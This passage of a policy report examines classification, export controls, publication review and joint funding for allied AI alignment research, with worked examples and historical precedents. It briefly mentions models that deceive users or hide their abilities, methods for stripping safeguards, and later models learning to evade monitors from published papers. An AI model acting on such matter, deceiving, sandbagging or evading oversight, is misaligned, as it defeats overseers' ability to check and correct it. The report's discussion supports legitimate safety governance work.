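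Classification also excludes most of the people who might notice a mistake. If each reader has a 5% chance of finding an error in a safety method, and they work independently, ten cleared readers have a 40% chance of finding it, while 100 readers have a 99% chance. Cleared readers may be more careful than the average reader of a public paper, but each of the ten would need about a 40% chance of finding the error, eight times as high, to match the larger group. The US Code's *Policy of Commission*, part of the law on atomic secrets, restricts sharing but also calls for "free interchange of ideas and criticism" as essential to scientific progress.

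Secrecy does further damage when it covers a solution to a safety problem. Developers would struggle to use a classified method for detecting deception by AI models, because most of their engineers have no clearance. Sharing the method through Five Eyes channels would also exclude six of the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, because only the other four belong to the Five Eyes.

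Classification seems to do more harm than good for most alignment research. Partners could develop methods openly with harmless test questions, then have a small cleared team repeat the experiment with the secret ones. Outsiders could check the method but would have to trust the team about the final scores. A second cleared team from another country could make the scores easier to trust by running the same test without seeing the first team's results.

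When the partners classify a finding, they should set an early end date. American officials can tie declassification to a date or an event, but if they can't identify one within ten years, they normally choose ten years, and by then the model will probably be long out of use. For a flaw that a developer can fix, the partners could set declassification for when the fix is released.

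## Export controls on knowledge, software and models

Export controls can cover knowledge that was never secret, so a declassified finding may still be restricted. Cremean (2026) defines US export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. These controls can affect alignment researchers, who seldom ship goods but routinely share information.

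Researchers can also export controlled knowledge without sending anything abroad. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's staff, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as ways to export. If a Japanese visitor to a Californian laboratory watches a colleague explain controlled source code on a whiteboard, US law treats this as a deemed export to Japan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls most civilian technology, applies this rule to technology and source code but not to object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. The visitor could therefore sometimes use a controlled program without a licence even when reading its source code would require one.

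A shared folder works in much the same way. Keeping properly encrypted files on a foreign server is generally not an export, but giving a foreign colleague the key is. A login is harder to classify. A login to a code repository lets a colleague read the code, while a login to a chatbot only lets them use the chatbot. Until June 2026, BIS had consistently treated such remote use as outside its rules.

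### Military and dual-use rules

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, other military items and the technical data needed to build or operate them. BIS runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) and many ordinary commercial ones. Most alignment research covered by either set falls under the EAR, but a study of a model that an air force has adapted to guide missiles could fall under ITAR.

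The EAR and ITAR treat nationality differently. Under the EAR, a release to a foreign person counts as an export to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Under ITAR, it counts as an export to every country where they have ever been a citizen or are now a permanent resident. A release to a British citizen who used to be an Iranian citizen is therefore an export to Britain under the EAR, but to both Britain and Iran under ITAR.

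American controls still apply to technology after it has left the United States. A partner may need American consent to pass it to a third country, much as it would under originator control for a secret document. It may even need consent to show the technology to its own staff. In *Deemed exports*, BIS gives the example of a firm in one country that receives controlled American technology and employs someone from another country. The firm must get any necessary licence before that employee sees the technology. *22 C.F.R. § 120.51*, part of ITAR, contains a similar rule for military data.

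Under the EAR, a foreign product is usually not subject to American control if controlled American content makes up no more than a quarter of its value. ITAR has no such allowance, so a British team that built one ITAR-controlled American component into a military testing tool could need State Department approval to give the tool to Japan.

British and EU law also control exports of technology by email or download, and an EU researcher can export a file by making it available online to people outside the EU. Neither has a general equivalent of the deemed export, so a conversation between colleagues in London usually needs no British licence, whatever their nationalities. Both exempt information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which means work done mainly to discover general principles rather than reach a practical goal. The American exemption also covers applied research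 if the researchers intend to publish it. A project to build a deception monitor for a particular product could therefore be exempt in California but not in London.

### How a project loses the research exclusion

The fundamental research exclusion is the main reason American universities can employ foreign scientists without applying for thousands of licences. It follows National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985. Under the directive, the government should leave federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and classify it if national security requires control. The EAR's version, in section 734.8 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published, provided the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security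 reasons.

A single sentence in a contract can remove this protection. Suppose a university team is studying how models hide their abilities, and its funder adds a clause that forbids publication without the funder's written approval:

1. The team signs, so it is no longer free to publish.
2. The law therefore stops treating the results as "intended to be published", and the exclusion no longer applies to them.
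3. The results become subject to the EAR, and the university has to check whether they match an entry on the Commerce Department's control list.
4. If they do, the university checks whether that entry requires a licence for each foreign colleague's country.
5. Any colleague who needs a licence has to wait for it before seeing the results.

Many projects would get through the last three steps without a licence, since the control list leaves out most software and exports to allies are often exempt. But the university would have to do the checking and be liable for mistakes. It could regain the exclusion if the funder dropped the clause.

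A funder can ask to read a paper before publication without forfeiting the exclusion if it only wants to protect patent rights or remove confidential information that it supplied. But Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in California, warns its staff that accepting citizenship restrictions on who may join the team does forfeit the exclusion. A partner government that insisted on a team of Five Eyes citizens to make the project more secure could therefore bring all the project's results under export control.

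Researchers can also lose the exclusion by being cautious. Under a note to the regulation (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), results can become subject to the EAR once a researcher or institution decides to keep them restricted. Suppose a team finds a way to strip the safeguards from a downloadable model and decides not to publish the method for safety reasons. The team must then check the export rules before telling the Canadian institute. Allies should agree in advance on a lawful channel for such warnings, because researchers are most likely to withhold the most dangerous findings.

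The exclusion covers what the research produces, but not controlled technology that someone supplies for the research. This limit also matters a great deal for alignment. If a company lends a university its confidential training code, the code may still be controlled even though the university's published findings are not.

### Controls on model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which included the first American export control written for model weights. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with broad exceptions for companies from close allies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded weights that a developer had published. This exclusion made legal sense because anyone could already download those weights, but it meant the rule didn't cover the copies that are hardest to control.

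The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026, including the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Even if it had stayed in force, the control would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, because they fell below the threshold, according to training figures that the company's Jared Kaplan gave in December.

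The Commerce Department had meanwhile used a faster method on 12 June, when it imposed a licence requirement for foreign users of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models by sending the company a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that officials seemed to be worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed the technique and thought other public models could do the same things. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

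AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Under the letter, AISI would presumably have needed a licence to continue, as would any other allied institute. Two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners", but only for Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that access would start to return the next day.

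The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that it treated remote use of a model as an export, although BIS had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it also applied to Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the department withdrew the requirement so soon that a court may never rule on whether it was lawful.

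As of early December 2026, the United States has no standing export control specific to model weights. General rules still restrict exports to embargoed countries and certain military users, and the control list has specific entries for some hacking tools. Code that an AI agent wrote to break into a test network might therefore need a licence even if the agent itself did not. The greater risk for a joint project is another letter, which could arrive on a Friday afternoon, as the June one did, and take effect at once.

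### One project with three foreign researchers

Suppose a laboratory in California has permission to study an unreleased American model that sometimes deceives its users. A Canadian researcher joins from Toronto, a Japanese researcher is visiting the laboratory, and a third researcher works in London. The London researcher was born in Iran and was an Iranian citizen before she became British. The laboratory and the three researchers want to share analysis code, the model's activations and the company's notes on how it trained the model.

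They can share the analysis code straight away if they wrote it for the project and intend to publish it. The exclusion does not cover the company's notes, because they were supplied for the research. Sending the notes to Toronto is an export to Canada, showing them to the visitor is a deemed export to Japan, and sending them to London is an export to Britain. Probably none of these needs a licence today, unless the notes match another entry on the control list. But if the British researcher opened the folder while visiting her family in Tehran, she would be exporting it to Iran, which American law almost entirely forbids.

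The activations look like results because the researchers produced them, but a large set might reveal confidential details of the model, so the company may forbid publication. The safest course is to treat unpublished activations like the company's notes and release only the measurements that go into the paper.

Now suppose the US Air Force asks the team to check whether a version that helps fly armed drones has the same flaw. The details of that version could be technical data under ITAR. The Japanese researcher would need a licence. The Canadian might not, since ITAR exempts some unclassified exports to Canada. Showing the data to the British researcher would count as an export to Iran as well as Britain, so the State Department would normally refuse a licence.

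| Researcher | Results meant for publication | Company's confidential notes | Military technical data | Using the model under a letter like June's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian in Toronto | No licence | Probably no licence | Licence, unless the Canadian exemption applies | Licence |
| Japanese visitor in California | No licence | Probably no licence | Licence | Licence |
| Iranian-born Briton in London | No licence | Probably no licence | Normally refused, with narrow exceptions | Licence |

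University guidance can make her position look even worse. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* tells staff that the State Department considers a person's country of birth, although ITAR's definition refers to citizenship and permanent residence. A cautious administrator might therefore exclude someone who was born in Iran but never held Iranian citizenship. Her British employer could also break British equality law by removing her from the team because of her origins. The partners would do better to keep the military test in a separate project with its own staff than to let it determine who can work on the rest.

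### AUKUS as a test of sharing without licences

Australia, the UK and the US announced AUKUS, a defence partnership, in September 2021. Under its first pillar, Australia will get nuclear-powered submarines. The second covers joint work on other military technology, including AI, quantum devices, undersea systems and hypersonic missiles. The three were already close intelligence partners, so they should have been able to share technology without licences if any allies could.

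Companies at first faced delays much like the Technical Cooperation Program's long waits to send equipment. The United States had already tried to fix this by signing defence trade treaties with Britain and Australia in 2007. The treaties were meant to remove the need for many licences, but they took five years or more to come into force. Companies then made little use of them, because they excluded so much technology and came with so many conditions that an ordinary licence was often easier.

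In December 2023 Congress told the State Department to exempt Australia and the United Kingdom from most ITAR licensing once the department found that their export controls were comparable to American ones. The department was not ready to make that finding in April 2024 but made it in August. The exemption, section 126.7 of ITAR, took effect on 1 September 2024, almost three years after the AUKUS partnership began.

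To qualify, a transfer must stay within the three countries, and both parties must have approval. American organisations must register with the State Department, while British and Australian ones must join a list of authorised users, which involves checks by their own government and the American one. The item must also not be on the Excluded Technologies List, which includes much missile technology. Classified items can qualify, but the usual security rules still apply. For transfers that do not qualify, the State Department aims to decide on a licence within 30 days if the transfer is between governments and 45 days in most other cases.

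The authorised-user list is probably the best idea in the scheme. It lets governments approve an organisation once instead of reviewing every file it receives, which suits software that changes weekly. But approving an organisation does not settle whether every employee can have access. The State Department added an exception for people who hold British or Australian citizenship along with another nationality, but they generally need a Secret-level clearance. The Iranian-born researcher might qualify after vetting if her employer was on the list.

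To get the exemption, Australia tightened its own law. Since 2024 it has required a permit to give controlled technology to many foreigners inside Australia, much like the American deemed export rule. The law exempts fundamental research and the citizens of about 25 countries, including Canada and Japan. A laboratory in Sydney can now work more easily with one in Boston, but may need a permit to show the same controlled work to a doctoral student from India.

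#### The AI work and the evidence on speed

The partners shared AI models before the exemption existed. In April 2023 they flew a mixed group of drones over a military training area in England to find and track targets. They exchanged models and retrained some of them while the drones were in the air. In a later trial in Australia, they tested whether robotic vehicles could cope with electronic attacks. This was mostly work on military performance and reliability, although checking that a retrained model still does what its operators want is close to alignment research. The 2023 trial suggests that existing permissions were good enough for a planned demonstration. An exemption should help more with unplanned work, such as when a researcher learns that a colleague abroad needs a file the next day.

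The Australian government estimated that the exemption would cover more than 70% of American defence exports to Australia that are subject to ITAR. It also expected its own reforms to remove the need for about 900 Australian permits a year. These figures measure how much trade is eligible. Eligible transfers no longer wait for a State Department decision, which is a gain, but the figures do not show how much sooner anything arrived or whether whole projects finish earlier.

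One item that needs a licence can still hold up a whole project. Suppose a project needs five items from the United States, and each independently has a 70% chance of qualifying for an exemption. The chance that all five qualify is about 17%, so most such projects would need at least one licence. An alignment exemption should cover everything a typical experiment needs, including the model, the test code and the raw results, because covering most items by value could still leave researchers waiting.

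In April 2024, BIS removed most of the remaining EAR licence requirements for Britain and Australia, giving them treatment close to Canada's. For most alignment research, this change probably matters more than section 126.7. It helps with unclassified dual-use technology, and neither side has to join a list. Japan did not get the same treatment, and neither the BIS change nor section 126.7 would have protected British researchers from the June letter.

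### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to protect the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. One of its aims is to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026).

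Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists five working groups that the governments proposed, on innovation policy, adoption of advanced AI, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. The last is the obvious place to discuss how allied researchers could share sensitive models, but none is specifically about alignment or joint research. Canada and France are not among the ten nations, although both belong to the international network of AI institutes.

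Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reported that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The declaration also creates no exemption like the one in AUKUS, so a researcher who needed a licence on 14 November still needed one on 16 November. Bureaucracy Times adds that the governments left open how they would carry out their commitments. The State Department has said it intends to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, though the money is for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains.

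Signing did little to protect Singapore from new export controls. The day after the signing, BIS filed the rule that rescinded the old control on weights. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries, because BIS saw a high risk that someone there would divert them. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting rules. If allied governments built a shared computing centre for alignment research in Singapore, an American cloud company could therefore import the chips more easily than the Singaporean government could.

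## The right to publish

Most export controls stop applying to a finding once researchers have published it, so anyone who can hold up a paper has a lot of power over a joint project. Contracts usually grant that power as pre-publication review, a term that can cover different rights. A reviewer with a right to comment can suggest changes to the draft, but the authors may ignore them. A reviewer with a right to delay can postpone publication for a set time, after which the authors can publish. A reviewer with a veto can block publication until it consents, with no time limit.

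### Who may hold up a paper

A funder rarely needs more than a right to comment, perhaps with a short delay to allow for a patent application. A funder with a veto could suppress a result that made its programme look bad, and in the United States the project would also lose the fundamental research exclusion because of the veto. At the other extreme, the founding convention of CERN, the European physics laboratory, requires publication.

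A partner government has a good claim to a veto over publishing secret material it supplied, and originator control already gives it one. The veto should not extend to the rest of the paper. If AISI contributed 20 secret questions to a test of 500, it could reasonably require that the paper leave those questions out, but it should not be able to block the finding that the model cheated on the other 480.

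The company whose model the researchers studied will want time to fix any flaw, which a delay in publication provides. It will also want to remove confidential information. This can do nearly as much damage as a veto if the company alone decides what is confidential and removes as much evidence as Anthropic did from METR's assessment. Partners could ask a neutral person to settle disputes over what is confidential, and let the authors disclose that the company removed something.

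Review periods in ordinary research contracts are fairly short. Under the EU's standard grant agreement, authors give the other participants 15 days' notice, during which a participant can object if publication would significantly harm its legitimate interests. If one does, the authors must protect those interests before they publish, and the agreement sets no deadline for settling the matter. Many EU teams also sign a model contract called DESCA, which lengthens the notice to 45 days but limits the delay to 90 days from the objection. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, has advised universities that a company sponsor can reasonably ask for 30 to 60 days to file a patent.

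Reviews can delay a paper much longer when they happen in turn. Suppose a funder has 30 days to review a paper, a partner government 45 and a company 30, and each may then delay publication by 90 days. If all three receive the draft on the same day, the authors can publish after 135 days at the latest. If each reviewer waits for the previous one to finish, the authors may have to wait 375 days, by which time the developer may have withdrawn the model. A change that the company requests at the end could also send the paper back to the funder. The partners can prevent most of these delays by sending the draft to everyone at once, allowing one round of changes and treating silence as consent.

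### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

In the late 1970s, university researchers began publishing strong methods of encryption, a subject the National Security Agency (NSA) had previously had almost to itself. In the summer of 1980, the NSA reviewed grant proposals sent to the National Science Foundation by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, co-inventors of the widely used RSA method. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) records that the NSA expected open publication of the probable results to seriously harm national security. The NSA suggested that both men contact it about funding instead, which would presumably have given it more say over what they published.

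The NSA and cryptography researchers settled on a voluntary scheme in 1981. Authors could send the agency their papers before publication, and it could request changes but not require them. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, saw this as the end of mathematicians' freedom from government restraint. In practice the NSA seldom objected, and cryptography grew into a large open field.

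A government agency with only a right to comment on a paper could still, in effect, block it when the author's employer wanted to stay on good terms with the government. In 1989 Xerox decided not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. Someone passed a copy to John Gilmore, a computer activist, who posted it online. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists review clauses in university grants and NSA review of conference material among the causes of conflict between academic and government cryptographers.

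These events are weak evidence that voluntary review can keep a dangerous finding from spreading, because the NSA asked for so little. But they suggest that researchers will tolerate a reviewer who rarely objects and whose requests they can refuse.

### The bird-flu papers

In 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other in Wisconsin, both with American government funding. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December, an American biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details someone would need to repeat the work. The board could not enforce this, but the journals held the papers while they considered it.

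The plan depended on giving the full details to scientists and health officials who needed them. No government had a list of such people or a quick way to make one, and American officials warned that export controls and freedom-of-information law would hinder the plan. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing in full after a further delay. The American board examined revised papers in March and voted for publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's, reversing its earlier position. The journals published both in full that spring and summer.

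The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad, although EU law exempts basic scientific research. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the exemption applied. A joint alignment project with authors in two countries could easily face the same question under each country's export rules.

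Much of the trouble came from starting the review after the teams had finished the experiments. In March 2012, the American government told its agencies to look for such risks when they fund a project and while the work is under way. Alignment funders could do the same, for example by agreeing on what a team may publish before the team starts training a model to sabotage software.

### The cryptography findings of late 2026

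Anthropic's release of its lattice results is a good example of staged disclosure, in which researchers share a finding with a small group first and then with more people in steps. Lattice cryptography is a leading kind of post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic gave its results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. It also showed them to the American government, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Anthropic published the results two weeks later, on the same day as the panel's assessment.

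The most prominent result was a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few for the attack to break the weakest versions of the American standards. The panel expected others to improve the attack but advised organisations to keep moving to those standards. Ryan (2026) also explained the next day, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. People who heard about the attack could therefore learn almost immediately how little it threatened them, though Matishak and Martin describe a backlash from security experts who pointed out that useful quantum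 computers are still years away.

A much less orderly disclosure came the same week. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in cryptography in current use and had told the American government privately. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a 2 December notice in which the NSA announced that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat". That same day, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not identify the affected methods.

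Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but said questions about who had made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Britain knew enough to warn its public but evidently left the Americans to explain the threat.

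Others started guessing what was affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the head of Cloudflare, an internet security company, advised people to assume that both main kinds of web encryption were. A cryptography programmer worked out a more specific target from the list of methods that the NSA wanted operators to remove. Schneier later said that a reliable source had named the same target. Cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an American official assuring people they didn't need to hoard food.

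Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI tried to calm matters with a joint statement on 5 December. They said they had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when" and would not publish their methods. They gave no date for releasing the details. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government had explained whether the discoveries broke the affected methods or only weakened the assumptions behind them.

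Anthropic could release the lattice attack with little risk because nobody can carry it out, but a practical attack on the encryption that banks use would be far more dangerous to publish. It would therefore be unfair to say that governments should have published everything. But an independent panel could have examined the secret findings and told the public how serious they were without describing the method. Soghoian argues for a similar arrangement, in which cryptographers would be briefed and then free to talk. The public could at least act on the vague warning by moving to post-quantum encryption. With an alignment flaw, there may be no safer model to switch to, so users would need to know which tasks to stop giving their current model.

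*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) cites two unnamed people who say the NSA is considering taking a "first look" at significant AI-assisted findings in code-breaking and requiring American security clearances for people who do sensitive work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the agency's request. A first look would only let the agency read a finding early, but if the company had to wait for an answer before publishing, the agency could delay publication, or block it by never answering. One of the sources added that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to decide who sees such research and when. If the United States applied the same rules to alignment, a Canadian who helped to discover a flaw could be barred from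 reading the report on it.

### The argument for publishing

Publishing an alignment finding lets outsiders check it, lets every developer use it and helps attract researchers. Each would be a reason to publish even if the others proved false.

Outsiders catch mistakes that authors miss, but CIRG's work shows that selected experts can do a good deal of the checking before publication. They can replace outsiders less well in alignment research, where the most useful check is often to try a method on a different model. That takes many teams with different models, and the authors may not know in advance which teams could help.

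Developers can use an alignment method only if they know about it. Governments could protect most users by sending it privately to the few companies that make the strongest models. But private sharing would not reach smaller developers or people who modify downloadable models, and governments would have to decide whether to include Chinese companies, whose users also benefit from safer AI.

Researchers build their careers on papers, so many will prefer a job that lets them publish. Geo News reports frustration among AI researchers and cryptographers over the current pause. But frustrated people often stay, so this is only weak evidence that a secret programme would lose its best staff.

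### The argument for holding back

The argument for withholding a finding has four premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. Somebody could use the finding to do harm.
2. They would not soon discover it anyway.
3. The people who know it can keep it secret.
4. Secrecy hinders attackers more than it hinders defenders.

The first is clearly true of a method for stripping a model's safeguards and rarely true of a theorem. Alignment research also has an unusual version of the problem, because developers train models on published text. A later model could learn to evade a monitor from a paper that explains how it works, and a model that has seen an honesty test's questions may pass without being honest.

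The second premise looks doubtful for findings that several companies could make. Anthropic and OpenAI found their cryptographic weaknesses separately, and one of Geo News' sources cites estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, secrecy may gain about three months, and Anthropic has already lost nearly two months of research to the pause. Soghoian told Reuters there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The premise is more plausible for a flaw in one company's unreleased model, which outsiders cannot study.

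The guesses about the NSA's list show how hard it is to keep a finding secret while telling people how to protect themselves. Attackers would likewise learn where to look from an allied warning to stop using a particular monitor. Secrecy can still help defenders when one developer can repair the flaw quietly. If nobody can repair it, secrecy leaves everyone who relies on the model exposed.

Since all four premises must be true, anyone who wants to withhold a finding should have to justify withholding that particular finding. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 41%.

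### Between publication and secrecy

Authors can sometimes **publish the method without the hazardous details** if the two are easy to separate. For example, a team can release the code that scores a test but not the questions. When the method is itself the hazard, authors can often still report how hard they tried. CIRG urged AI companies to disclose which systems resisted their attacks and how much effort they had made. An alignment team could similarly report that testers failed to break a safeguard in 500 hours, without describing the most promising attempts.

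**A delay with a fixed end** suits a flaw that somebody can fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days, then publishes the details even if there is no fix. This gives the maker a strong reason to hurry. Retraining a large model may take longer than repairing a program, so alignment partners might choose a longer period, but the delay should end unless someone justifies extending it. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments like Fouchier's, but it lasted about a year. The partners should therefore set a maximum, and the company that the paper would embarrass should not be able to extend the delay alone.

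**Release to a vetted list** makes more sense for material that stays dangerous but other researchers need, such as the weights of a capable model trained to sabotage software. The bird-flu dispute suggests that partners have to draw up the list, and settle any export questions, before they need it. They could approve named researchers for a particular finding instead of choosing only people with security clearances, and include some with no stake in the project. Before the authors start, the contract should guarantee that they keep access to their own work whatever their nationality.

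## Binational and coalition research funds

Whoever pays for research usually writes the contract, including its terms on publication. When several governments pay, they must first agree how to combine their money and who will choose the projects.

### Ways of combining money

Partners in a common pot merge their money and spend it on the best proposals, regardless of the winners' countries. Partners in a virtual common pot judge the proposals together, but each funder pays only for the projects it chooses, usually those of its own country's researchers.

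Suppose Britain, Canada and Japan each offer £10 million for alignment projects that cost £1 million apiece, and the 30 best proposals include 18 from Britain, eight from Canada and four from Japan. A common pot would fund all 30. In a virtual common pot, where each country funds only its own researchers, Britain would run out of money after ten projects, leaving eight of the best 30 unfunded. Canada and Japan would fund all 12 of theirs and have £8 million left, which they could keep or spend on weaker proposals.

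The common pot would send £8 million from Canadian and Japanese taxpayers to British laboratories. A Japanese finance minister might find that hard to defend, even though Japan could use the published findings as freely as Britain. Some shared laboratories avoid this political problem with a fair return rule, which gives each country contracts in proportion to what it paid.

In a lead-agency arrangement, one national funder reviews a joint proposal for both countries, and each funder then pays for its own researcher. Without one, a British and a Canadian researcher may each have to apply to a national funder, and the project fails if either funder refuses. If each funder accepts one proposal in five and they decide independently, the project has a 4% chance. Two panels would often agree about a good proposal, so the real chance is probably higher, but still well below one in five. The other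 funder has to trust the lead agency's judgement, which should be easier in alignment than in most fields, because few countries have enough specialists to review the proposals well.

These three arrangements determine how partners spend money, whereas an endowment is a source of it. The partners pay in a large sum once, invest it and spend the income, so they do not need a new budget every year.

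### The BIRD Foundation

The United States and Israel set up three research foundations in the 1970s and paid equal shares of each endowment. One of them, the Binational Industrial Research and Development Foundation (BIRD), has helped American and Israeli companies develop products together since 1977. The governments raised its endowment from the original $60 million to $110 million in 1984, according to the Economic Strategy Institute's *A Certain Future for the U.S.-Israel Technology Partnership*, an evaluation from around 2011.

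The governments also share control equally. BIRD Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists three governors from each country, including one co-chair from each. The American governors represent the departments of Commerce, State and the Treasury, and the Israeli governors represent the economy ministry, the finance ministry and the Israel Innovation Authority. If each country's governors vote together, neither side can outvote the other. The Innovation Authority and NIST, the parent body of the US centre, appoint the expert reviewers, so each proposal gets a review from both countries but needs only one decision.

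Under the rules in BIRD Foundation's *The BIRD Model*, an American and an Israeli company apply together, and BIRD pays up to half the cost of their project, to a maximum of $1.5 million. Each company must account for at least 30% of the budget, which makes it hard to add a foreign partner in name only. BIRD pays the first instalment once everyone has signed, and later ones about every six months, after approving a progress report. It cannot support products meant only for military use.

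The companies normally repay BIRD at 5% of sales. They owe the amount of the grant if they finish repaying within a year of completing the project, and the total then rises in steps to 150% of the grant from the fifth year. Suppose BIRD gives $1 million towards a product that goes on to sell $10 million a year. The companies would pay $500,000 a year and finish in the third year, when the total is 125%, having repaid $1.25 million plus an adjustment for inflation. If the product earned nothing, BIRD would generally not ask for its money back.

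BIRD takes no shares in the companies and claims no intellectual property. The companies must settle ownership in a contract with each other, which BIRD reviews before they sign it. Partners find it much easier to agree on who owns a finding before they know what it is worth. An alignment fund could require the same kind of contract with little effort.

By the end of 2025, BIRD's general programme had approved 1,086 projects and paid $412 million in grants. Companies had repaid $119 million, or 29 cents per dollar granted, and the endowment had earned about $351 million in interest. Repayments and interest have therefore covered nearly half a century of grants, leaving the two governments' $110 million endowment intact.

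The repayments would not suit alignment research well. A university that publishes a way to detect deception has no sales to share, and a fund that collected 5% of revenue would have a reason to prefer methods that could be sold. Few universities could pay half the cost of a project, either. BIRD's newer programmes on energy, homeland security and cybersecurity let a research institute take the place of one of the companies. An alignment fund might use the same model for commercial tools, such as monitoring software, and pay the full cost of everything else.

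### The Binational Science Foundation

The Binational Science Foundation (BSF), which the two governments founded in 1972, is a closer model for alignment because it supports academic research. Its endowment rose from $60 million to $100 million in 1984. According to the Economic Strategy Institute, BSF funds projects from interest and receives no repayments. Around 2011 it was awarding $15 million a year, or 15% of the endowment. Interest alone probably could not cover that, but BSF had also begun to raise money from donors.

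Every application to the U.S.-Israel Binational Science Foundation (BSF) needs at least one American and one Israeli scientist. This ensures that the money pays for cooperation and avoids arguments about which country won more grants. Another binational foundation, for agricultural research, also divides each project's budget equally between the two countries.

A fund that requires joint applicants has to reject excellent proposals from a single country, and the country with fewer specialists limits how many projects the fund can support. If one partner has 40 researchers who could lead an alignment project, the other has six, and each can lead only one at a time, the fund can support at most six projects at once. The rule makes more sense when the governments mainly want to build a relationship than when they want the best research on a problem.

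### How good the evidence is

The three foundations commissioned the Economic Strategy Institute's evaluation when they wanted more money. Israel had agreed to add funding for 2012 to 2016, but the United States had not decided whether to match it. The institute drew on earlier evaluations and more than 100 interviews, and strongly recommended that the American government pay.

Its claims of success are generous. It credits BSF researchers with isotopes that made an early form of PET scanning for cancer possible, compares the whole PET market with BSF's spending, and calls the return "nearly infinite". But many other inventions went into PET scanners, and doctors later switched to different isotopes. It also counts 38 Nobel laureates among the scientists on BSF projects, but some may have won grants because they were already eminent.

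The jobs estimate is even weaker. The evaluation estimates 18,000 to 50,000 American jobs, and possibly 200,000 or more, assuming that every $200,000 of economic benefit creates one job. At that rate, 200,000 jobs would require $40 billion of benefits, but the evaluation reports about $5 billion for BIRD's projects and $1.7 billion for ten leading agricultural ones. It argues that most benefits arrive after the foundations stop tracking a project, which may be true but doesn't justify a specific number.

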